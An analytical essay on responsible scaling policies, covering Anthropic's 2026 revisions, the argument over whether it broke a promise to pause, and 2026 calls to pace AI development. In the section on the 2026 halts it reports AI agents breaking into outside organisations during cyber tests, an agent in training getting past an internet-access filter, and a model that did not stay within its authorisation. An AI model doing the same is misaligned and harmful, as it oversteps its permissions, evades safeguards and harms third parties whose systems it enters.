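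Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, covering all its public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk. It has to say when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if rival models already pose a similar one. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, normally decide whether to proceed. If they rely heavily on the argument that other developers impose much of the risk anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve. The report must then compare Anthropic's safeguards with those of its rivals and describe what the company has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

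These rules are a considerably weaker version of ARC Evals' condition that a company admit when its scaling is no longer safe. ARC Evals wanted the company to exhaust its alternatives before continuing, whereas Anthropic has to describe its campaigning but need not have tried everything. A commenter on Karnofsky's post also noticed that a report must explain whether the benefits justify the risks, but no rule requires the chief executive to act on the answer.

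Anthropic's policy requires outside review only when a report covers a model past the AI research threshold and the public version omits important information. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in the company. Karnofsky thought the requirement should ideally start earlier, but said Anthropic had almost no experience with such reviews and did not want to promise one before it had found suitable reviewers.

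### When Anthropic still promises to wait

Appendix A contains the new policy's only firm commitments to delay. It distinguishes three situations:

- Anthropic has a model past the AI research threshold, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will delay development and release until it has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
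- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument for safety. It will match or exceed their overall protection, and delay if necessary.
- A competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. It will make a significant effort to match the safeguard but won't necessarily delay.

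This does not commit Anthropic to any delay in a close race with at least one careless competitor, which is the situation it says it fears. In version 3.1, Anthropic added that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but that leaves the choice with the company.

One critic concluded that Anthropic now promised only to be as safe as the least safe company. This is roughly right about pauses but too harsh on the policy as a whole, since the ASL-3 protections do not depend on what rivals do. Karnofsky defended the appendix only mildly, as a way to signal intentions. He thought it had little upside or downside because a company rarely knows how well its rivals protect their models.

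Anthropic kept revising the policy. Version 3.2 (29 April) let the Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 (26 May) changed the threshold for new weapons. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, a model crosses that threshold if it can replace the rare specialists needed to develop such a weapon. The weapon now only has to be capable of harm comparable to COVID-19.

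The threshold for AI research became harder to reach. In version 3.1, the pace of AI progress had to be double what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. By version 3.4, it also had to be double the fastest pace the company had observed without such help over at least three generations of models. Anthropic still declined to act alone on its industry-wide recommendations.

### Anthropic's reasons

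The company mainly argued that if one developer paused and others did not, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen. A critic commenting on Karnofsky's post recalled that the first policy had taken the opposite position, that dangerous models from other companies would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's models to be dangerous too.

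Besides the unclear test results, Anthropic gave two reasons for the change: American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and a company acting alone might be unable to meet the requirements for higher levels. For example, RAND described its own standard for stopping the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible", and meeting it would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic said it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

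Karnofsky gave a more uncomfortable reason. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable probability that, within two years, its models would cross thresholds that people at the company took to require security against attacks by states. He saw no way to have that security in time without pausing, possibly for years, or doing something equivalent. He therefore thought that declaring a threshold crossed would be extremely damaging to the company and bring little public benefit. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the relevant abilities, or that the safeguards would be ready. He did not think Anthropic had actually made unreasonable decisions.

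The decisions were getting harder. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the new policy, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold for AI research. It said this determination took more subjective judgment than it would have liked, and it published a report on the risk of sabotage as a precaution.

A critic took Karnofsky's account as evidence that Anthropic could not govern itself, because the company had noticed a temptation to understate the danger and responded by removing the penalty for admitting the danger. Karnofsky replied that he had meant psychological pressure, not orders from executives, and that people feel such pressure under any system of governance.

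He was probably right that staff will report danger more honestly if the report doesn't halt the company. But under the original policy, one purpose of an honest report was to trigger a pause. An independent judge could have taken the pressure off staff while keeping the pause, though Karnofsky had difficulty finding suitable reviewers, which suggests that nobody was ready to do the job in early 2026.

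### Was a promise broken?

In the discussion under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Habryka wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast. The phrase refers to Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him up so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens. Habryka had been asking about a different promise he thought Anthropic had made, not to advance the state of the art. Employees disputed that one but told him the RSP was an explicit commitment and he should hold the company to it. Some also said Anthropic was aiming to withstand state-backed hackers and would pause if it couldn't. He considered the new version of the policy a "meaningful breaking of a promise".

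As a public example, he cited comments in which Hubinger insisted that the policy was clear about when Anthropic would pause. Hubinger replied that he had been describing the policy's text, which was clear, and that nobody in that exchange had asked whether Anthropic might change it.

Habryka compared this to a website that promises never to share its users' private messages, then changes its privacy policy and shares them. He argued that a company has not committed to something if it can drop the commitment whenever it likes. He also pointed out that a prediction market he and Hubinger had set up made no exception for changes to the policy.

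Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. But he wrote that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Habryka exempted him from the accusation because Karnofsky's writing had long mentioned escape clauses. Another critic said that people had relied on the promise when making career decisions. Karnofsky thought there was probably some truth in this, but he was surprised to have seen so few details of who had promised what to whom.

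Anthropic's description of the old policy supports Habryka. In the introduction to the new version, the company wrote that it had been committed to making its models acceptably safe "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the pause had always depended on what rivals did. Anthropic had openly reserved the right to revise the policy, so the change did not break its rules. But employees had offered the policy as a reason to trust the company, and their assurance turned out to be false.

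### Was the change wise?

Karnofsky thought a company pausing alone in the political climate of 2026 would look deluded and alarmist, energise its competitors, and probably help them raise money and recruit. He also thought a company is more credible when it asks for a general slowdown while it is winning. He did not rule out a pause by one company in future, and had written a private document about when it might be right, but he did not trust anyone to define those circumstances in advance.

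He also argued that people work harder toward goals they can reach. The ASL-3 goal of resisting jailbreaks had proved ambitious but achievable, and departments cooperated to reach it. The ASL-4 goals were so far out of reach that staff could either gamble on unlikely breakthroughs or make ordinary improvements and hope the deadline never came. He compared this to running five kilometres, which he would finish faster by trying to beat his own record than by trying to beat the world record.

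A commenter objected that the whole purpose of a commitment is to bind a company when keeping it looks like a bad idea. In nuclear deterrence, for example, retaliating after an attack may do nothing but harm, yet the prospect of retaliation can prevent the attack. On this view, Anthropic's promise might have discouraged a race if others had believed it, and considering only whether a pause would help in 2026 ignores what the promise could have done earlier.

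The analogy is imperfect because retaliation hurts a rival, while a competitor's pause may help it. Karnofsky made a similar point when he denied that the race was a prisoner's dilemma, since he thought some companies close behind the leaders would see a pause as an opportunity. A promise to stop could still reassure a company that preferred not to race, but not one that wanted to win.

Critics also objected to Anthropic's response to unclear evidence. One critic saw a reason to keep firm limits in the fact that no company can know it is acting safely if nobody can measure the danger well. Karnofsky disagreed that a stricter commitment is necessarily less reckless. A defender of the new policy pointed to its industry-wide recommendations, which let Anthropic say openly when its own practice falls short of them. Someone else doubted that the recommendations would persuade other companies while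 Anthropic declined to follow them, and compared Anthropic to a meat-eater preaching veganism.

Much of this depends on whether other companies or governments would have responded to a pause by Anthropic. Anthropic never paused, so neither side has direct evidence. Karnofsky's claim about motivation is easier to test, because outsiders can compare the goals in each Roadmap with what Anthropic does.

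### Was it predictable?

Habryka had told Anthropic employees for years that nobody could secure a model against state hackers without drastic measures, and that the company would change its ASL-4 security requirements before it had to meet them. He said many of them dismissed this and told him to defer to the company's security experts. He correctly predicted the change, and his reason closely resembles the one Anthropic later gave. Another participant, who disagreed with much of his argument, conceded that Habryka's view of RSPs had held up better than their own.

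One critic thought most people would have expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards, but not to drop the link between danger and a pause. Karnofsky, a senior adviser, answered that he would have expected fundamental changes to any brand-new method of managing risk. He had been urging Anthropic since February 2025 to drop the link, which was the central part of its policy. Anthropic described the policy as a public commitment that May, three months after he began.

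### The halts of 2026

Karnofsky wrote in February 2026 that he did not believe any frontier company would pause or slow down significantly on its own because of a responsible scaling policy. OpenAI and Anthropic halted some of their work within the next eight months.

OpenAI's first halt came closest to the original idea of an RSP, because a published threshold led the company to stop some of its work. On 7 August it said that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached the "Critical" level of cyber ability in its policy. It paused internal work on Astra where that work did not meet new, stricter controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level. Two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers, but reserved its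 full cyber abilities for a small group of testers.

The August pause in training came after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a July test of their cyber abilities. OpenAI later put a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

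Anthropic had a similar reason to stop. In July it disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests. It reported at the end of August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. By then it had given up its general promise to pause, so these steps were voluntary, as version 3.1 of its policy allowed.

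OpenAI paused again in September, and news reports attributed the decision to different incidents. The Press Trust of India traced it to 20 September, when an agent in training got past a filter on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press connected it instead with agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, which left the company to decide when that condition had been met.

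Later that month, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. Capability thresholds do not measure how a model tends to behave. OpenAI has since released its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

One of these halts began with a published threshold, and the others with an incident or a bad test result that managers judged serious enough. The companies were more willing to stop than Karnofsky's prediction might suggest, and they stopped without waiting for their rivals. But the people who wrote the first RSPs wanted companies to stop before a model did damage, and by August both companies' models had broken into other organisations' systems. The known pauses in August lasted only weeks, whereas Karnofsky had thought that meeting the old policy's higher requirements might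 take a pause of years.

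## Why did people with similar fears take opposite sides?

In 2023 Karnofsky put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI above 10% and said he would pause AI worldwide if it were up to him. He also spent months helping companies adopt RSPs. Campos, Soares and Leahy had similar fears, and thought the policies were inadequate or harmful. A commenter on Karnofsky's post *We're not ready* found its first half very close to their own views, and wondered how much his financial interests explained his support for RSPs.

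Money may be part of the reason, but the two sides also disagreed about how hard alignment is, what was politically feasible, how candid to be about the danger, and how far to trust the companies' leaders.

### How hard is alignment?

A policy that makes a company wait for better safeguards is useful only if someone can eventually build them. Soares doubted that anyone could build them for the current kind of AI. In his review for MIRI, he listed steps that governments should prioritize over company policies, such as capping training compute, monitoring AI chips and indefinitely halting development of better chips. He left alignment research off the list because he doubted that companies or regulators could tell whether it was making progress.

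William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, started from a lower estimate of the danger. *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes him putting the chance of an AI takeover at something like 1–40% and recommending many technical and political measures that would each help a bit. He was objecting to the 2025 book in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue for shutting down frontier development everywhere. Someone with MacAskill's view can support RSPs as one of these measures without expecting much from any single one.

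Pessimism alone doesn't justify rejecting responsible scaling policies. Suppose a policy removes a fifth of the danger. It would lower a 10% risk to 8% and a 95% risk to 76%, so in absolute terms it would do far more good if the pessimists are right. They have a reason to oppose it only if they also think it removes almost none of the danger or makes a halt less likely.

Beliefs about alignment also don't explain which side some of the main participants took. Karnofsky's range for the risk went up to 90%, and he thought that even decades of effort might not produce sufficient protection. Hubinger, interviewed for McLean's *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), said it was hard to imagine success without tools for understanding a model's internals, "unless we just get lucky". Both supported RSPs. Campos opposed RSPs with an argument that would apply to any dangerous industry that had not estimated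 its risks, even if its engineering problems turned out to be easy.

### What would politics allow?

Karnofsky wanted a broad coalition, and Hubinger wanted early wins that campaigners could build on. Neither thought it was wrong to campaign for a pause. Karnofsky wrote that at least someone should be trying it, partly to find out how far the public could be mobilised, but he was unsure whether to make it his own priority. He was uncomfortable fighting an improvement merely because people might mistake it for a solution.

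Alfour thought this approach was mistaken. In *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* (2026), he argued that most policymakers and members of the public had never heard of superintelligence, the risk of extinction or what it would take to prevent either. He thought policy organisations worried about respectability because they wrongly treated the problem as one of persuasion. Alfour had designed a campaign for ControlAI that put the whole case to officials directly. If he was right, officials who heard only a modest proposal in a meeting learned nothing about the main danger.

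The best account of how this looked from inside policy work is *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, a dialogue published on LessWrong in November 2023 between Habryka and someone who posts as OliviaJ. She had worked at Conjecture for about half a year before moving to Washington. She had heard secondhand of someone who lost standing in a Congressional office by raising the risk of extinction there. She also found the subject hard to fit into a meeting, because it took many steps of argument to connect an AI takeover to the policy she was recommending. She was often tempted to mention her main worry briefly and then talk about terrorists or foreign adversaries, which were also genuine concerns and needed less explaining.

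Habryka thought such caution had wasted years. In his account, people working on AI governance had long been the loudest in telling others to stay out of the media and talk less about extinction. This consensus weakened after the 2022 collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was a major donor to effective altruism. People then ignored the advice and went public, including through the Future of Life Institute's letter and an article by Yudkowsky in *Time*, and Habryka believed this had moved policy. He admitted that ChatGPT might explain the change equally well. OliviaJ was not convinced that anyone could have spoken so loudly before ChatGPT without the backlash people feared, and another reader thought FTX had almost nothing to do with it.

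Some critics of RSPs didn't think governments were essential. One of Karnofsky's readers accused effective altruists of a "policy fetish" and argued that ordinary people could stop the industry by treating work on AGI as shameful. Another reader replied that the companies were already too powerful for informal disapproval to slow them much.

Theories of political change best explain Karnofsky's position, since he said that he preferred a global pause but doubted he could get it. Others who shared that doubt reached different conclusions. Habryka never thought a pause was feasible in 2023, but he still considered RSPs a poor use of effort. According to a summary of his views that MIRI published, Soares thought the Earth should ideally take a break from work towards AGI, but "that move isn't available to us". He concluded that individual researchers and organisations should stop anyway, because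 each one that held back gave humanity more time even if nobody else followed. The companies' leaders thought that a developer that stopped alone would achieve little and lose its influence.

### How candid should people be?

The dispute was angriest over honesty, because Leahy and Alfour charged that silence about the danger amounted to lying. OliviaJ agreed with part of their complaint and also objected to how briefings described the risk. A typical briefing said that AI had immense potential and immense risks, and that governments should balance innovation with safety. She thought that each statement might be true, but that the briefing didn't sound like it came from someone who thought everyone might die. She suspected that officials who mentioned catastrophic risk in press releases didn't really believe there was a 10% chance of it.

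Habryka objected to concealment, though he was fairly tolerant of people who left extinction out of a conversation because it took too long to explain. He had often heard that effective altruists in Washington were recruiting one another into important policy positions, asking one another to keep their personal connections quiet, and punishing people who talked about them. He had trouble telling these methods from those of FTX's founder, who he said had also pursued favourable regulation through hidden alliances. He feared that the public would eventually discover a close-knit group with a lot of unexplained power and respond with something like McCarthyism. OliviaJ had encountered a milder form of this secrecy. A few people working on AI governance had told her that they would play down their friendship with her if anyone asked, and wanted her to do the same.

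Strict views on honesty could make a person hostile to RSPs, if the person thought that supporters were using them to avoid saying something harder. However, people with strict views and people with loose ones turned up on both sides:

- In the dialogue Habryka published an email he had sent to Yudkowsky in April 2023. It said that Alfour had pressed LessWrong to delete comments critical of OpenAI, on the ground that public criticism damaged diplomatic relations with the company. OliviaJ had heard a somewhat different account from Conjecture.
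- A banner on ControlAI's account on X had Amodei giving a one-in-four chance that AI would cause human extinction. One commenter pointed out that he had given 10–25% for something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation.
- Someone who worked on ControlAI's campaign had joined it on the lookout for deception, and came away impressed by Miotti's integrity. The same person found norms of honesty much weaker in Washington.
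- Christiano and Karnofsky both published frank estimates of the danger and both continued to support RSPs.

Honesty therefore explains the bitterness of the argument better than it explains who took which side.

### How far did people trust the companies?

A company that writes its own policy, judges its own test results and can revise the policy later is asking outsiders to trust its leaders. Several safety researchers saw little in the companies' history to justify that trust. Daniel Filan told McLean that if people deeply worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, an observer might think something was going wrong. Concern about safety had helped motivate the founders of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, and the three companies were now racing one another. Five of McLean's 17 interviewees thought it was probably bad that these companies existed.

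People who believed that competition weakens companies' good intentions expected it to weaken RSPs too, while those who thought Anthropic had made the industry more careful saw an RSP as a promise from allies. Habryka, who had long expected Anthropic to relax its security requirements, is the clearest example of a critic moved by distrust.

Supporters such as Hubinger and Christiano wanted outside checks and binding rules, so they were not asking for blind trust in AI companies. Soares's objection did not depend on distrusting anyone in particular, because he thought even a perfectly sincere company would be unable to make its models safe.

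### Jobs, money and friends

The conflicts of interest were public. Karnofsky opened *We're not ready* by disclosing his marriage to Anthropic's president and the resulting financial interests, and Hubinger opened *RSPs are pauses done right* by disclosing that he worked at Anthropic. Open Philanthropy had also given OpenAI $30 million, and Karnofsky had sat on OpenAI's board until 2021. A commenter on LessWrong described this as partly a trade of reputations, in which OpenAI could recruit from effective altruist circles and look responsible.

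Another commenter explained how such ties could affect people who owned no shares. Many newcomers to AI safety hope to work at a leading company, and they know that a reputation for criticising the companies would probably prevent this. The companies and Open Philanthropy also controlled a very large share of the field's money. According to this commenter, groups that criticised the companies came to be seen as "unilateralist" or "not serious". Some of the doubts about these groups were genuine, but people emphasised them more when a group was openly critical. The commenter had found it easier to criticise the companies after spending time in London and Washington, and suspected that someone moving the other way, to the San Francisco area, might feel that their judgment had improved too.

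By contrast, the person behind AI Lab Watch, which grades the companies' safety practices, had received overwhelmingly positive feedback from senior people in the field, though critics of the project were presumably less likely to get in touch.

Critics had interests as well. Campos worked on AI standards and recommended putting established standards at the centre of AI policy. The commenter who objected to ControlAI's banner disclosed that Open Philanthropy funded their employer.

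None of this settles whether RSPs were a good idea. Readers can check Karnofsky's argument about the dangers of a partial pause without considering his marriage. His conflict of interest matters more when he asked readers to trust his judgment, for example about how broad a coalition RSPs could attract. Nobody could verify that in 2023, so a small bias would have been hard to notice.

His interests were also mixed. The worldwide pause he said he preferred would probably have cost his family more than any other policy under discussion, so money can't explain why he endorsed it in principle, although it could help explain why he didn't campaign for it.

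It is also hard to tell whether people's jobs shaped their opinions or their opinions led them to their jobs. Someone who thinks careful companies can make AI safe has a reason to join one, while people who consider all frontier development reckless have a reason to stay away. Without a record of what Hubinger thought about company commitments before he moved from MIRI to Anthropic, his career fits both explanations equally well.

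### Effective altruists for, rationalists against?

People sometimes describe the dispute as one between effective altruists, who supported RSPs, and rationalists, who opposed them. The table applies this division to six people who wrote prominently about the policies in autumn 2023.

| Person | Ties | View of RSPs in 2023 | Does the label fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | Co-founded Open Philanthropy | For, as second best to a global pause | Yes |
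| Soares | A leader of MIRI | Inadequate, but stating conditions for a pause was a good first step | Mostly |
| Habryka | Runs the organisation behind LessWrong, and had assessed grants for an effective altruist fund | Doubted that they would make a company stop | Partly |
| Hubinger | Spent three years at MIRI, then joined Anthropic | For | No |
| Campos | Worked on AI standards, and posted his critique on the Effective Altruism Forum | Against the whole framework | No |
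| Wasil | Wrote with Miotti, and argued his case on the Effective Altruism Forum | The real policies fell far short of the ideal | No |

The label partly describes how people felt. OliviaJ thought pessimists who had come to distrust moderate effective altruists wanted an alternative. Conjecture attracted them because it suggested what individuals could do, and MIRI did not. But both communities contained supporters and critics, and the same people often argued on both websites.

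Closeness to the companies is a better predictor of which side people took. Karnofsky and Hubinger both had ties to Anthropic, and the four critics in the table worked outside the frontier companies. But this pattern partly follows from the definition of "lab-engaged researchers", and it doesn't show whether the ties or the opinions came first.

### Interviews and votes

Few people collected evidence on what the wider field thought. McLean, who works at the safety research group FAR.AI, interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. Three said that campaigning for a pause was a mistake, and one supported a pause. Asked a different question, three wanted to slow AI development in some way and one was against it. One interviewee, Alex Turner, would have liked a slower natural pace, but considered the pause proposals a panicked response to baseless theories of the danger.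 Nora Belrose argued that a pause would make alignment research worse, because researchers would have to test their ideas on weak models.

Three interviewees complained that the AI safety field was too close to the companies. Researchers who worked at them might want their own employer to win, and contracts limited what they could say even after leaving.

These numbers are weak evidence of how opinion was divided. McLean chose people partly for their diversity of views and partly because he could reach them. Many of his interviewees criticised MIRI, but none of the several people he approached there was available. He also warned that if three people raised a point, the other 14 might agree with it but not have mentioned it. His standard questions did not cover RSPs. One of Karnofsky's readers cited surveys to support a pause, but these were surveys of the general public, so they can't explain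 a split among specialists.

Votes on the Effective Altruism Forum roughly show what readers there liked. Hubinger's post scored 93, while the critique by Campos, posting as simeon_c, and Soares's review for MIRI scored 42 each. But aaguirre's critical comment under Hubinger's post also scored 42. Many readers evidently thought both the post and the objection deserved attention.

A post's score doesn't show how many readers agreed with it, because the forum subtracts downvotes and gives established users' votes more weight, and readers may upvote a post that they find useful but disagree with. Scores also depend on timing. David Krueger, an AI researcher, rejected both Hubinger's title and his claim that capability evaluations could be reliable, and got Hubinger to concede that the claim was probably too strong. Krueger's comment scored only 11, but he posted it more than five weeks after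 Hubinger's post, when fewer people were likely to see it. Scores from one forum also can't show whether effective altruists and rationalists voted differently.

### Where the line ran in 2026

By the summer of 2026, people in both camps were talking about slowing down. In June, Anthropic said its research institute would help build the systems that "a credible slowdown or pause would require". The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) replied that every state and company would have a strong incentive to cheat, and that an effective pause would need worldwide surveillance of computing.

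Pause advocates thought Anthropic was offering too little. *Alex Amadori's Shortform* mentions a post by two of his colleagues titled "Anthropic did not call for a pause". It also quotes Soares's complaint that a new post by Amodei had five large sections on subjects such as positive impact and the leadership of democracies, but a single line on losing control of AI.

MIRI was campaigning for a ban on superintelligence. Its June newsletter, *Announcing* (2026), reported that MIRI's chief executive had been due to debate such a ban with Dean Ball at Yale, but a travel delay kept Ball away. A month later, Ball, by then at OpenAI, signed a statement asking for the means to slow AI down. He did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but thought it would be negligent to have no plan for one.

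*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published on 28 July, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed it (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories wanted the option to slow down, because no company or country could easily do so alone, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described this position as an emerging consensus among the people building AI.

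An early count that Mowshowitz (the blogger thezvi) reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* gives some idea of who signed. The staff totals come from LinkedIn and are approximate.

| Company | Signatories | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

The number of employees who signed the statement is some evidence against the simple theory that company employees oppose anything that might slow their employer. But OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, so signing it probably carried little risk for their staff, and it did not commit any company to act.

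The signatories wanted different things. An OpenAI employee who posts as viemccoy opposed stopping. Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown "or an indefinite ban on AI development" and should build the capacity for either. The statement followed Karnofsky's 2023 method of proposing a preparation that people could support whatever they thought of the risk.

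Reactions to the letter repeated the old argument about politics. Mowshowitz thought its wording came as close as possible to the best trade-off between saying more and getting more important people to sign. Soares called it "decent by the standards of 2024", but too soft. He welcomed its admission that society might need to buy time, and its warning that AI could advance beyond anyone's ability to control it. He objected to the opening, which said that a dramatically better future was possible but not guaranteed. He said experts disagreed about whether AI's chance of destroying civilisation was 2–20% or above 90%, and that any authority would immediately close a bridge if engineers disagreed in a similar way about its chance of collapse.

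Company leaders went further in September, after the summer's security incidents and OpenAI's pauses. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Soares had written in 2023 that no responsible scaling was taking place, whereas Pachocki's statement still allowed some more time at full speed and an unspecified amount at lower speeds.

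In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up, though progress would still seem fast. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, summarised the plan as independent evaluators inside the companies, then coordination among labs in democratic countries, and eventually some coordination with China. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind expressed support. Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, and according to Alberto, Xi Jinping called the idea a "Cold War playbook".

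Amodei published a second part on 30 November, with proposals for legislation and a voluntary experiment. In the experiment, Anthropic would wait 14 days after training a model that advanced the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Olle Häggström, who wants development to stop, had compared the first essay to slowing a car from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he decided that 85 km/h would have been a fairer figure than 50. He assumed for the sake of argument that once AI began to improve itself, it would need six more generations of Claude to reach a decisive level of ability, in which case the 14-day waits would add 12 weeks in total.

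Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserted, with little argument, that AI would turn out well if everyone did their jobs. Lifland (2026), who works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, explained in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* why so much depends on that assumption. Amodei had written that pausing was "both infeasible and undesirable", that AI could be built safely, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Lifland thought that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China, so a slowdown by American companies alone could not be enough.

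Amodei and Lifland both wanted to slow down, but they disagreed about how hard alignment is. Lifland thought the best course was to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international deal. He suggested two models for the deal, including a draft treaty by MIRI researchers under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit training and track AI chips. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume development as slowly as the United States could without losing. Even his call for an immediate pause therefore included something like a competitor clause, though he would use it only after a pause and failed negotiations.
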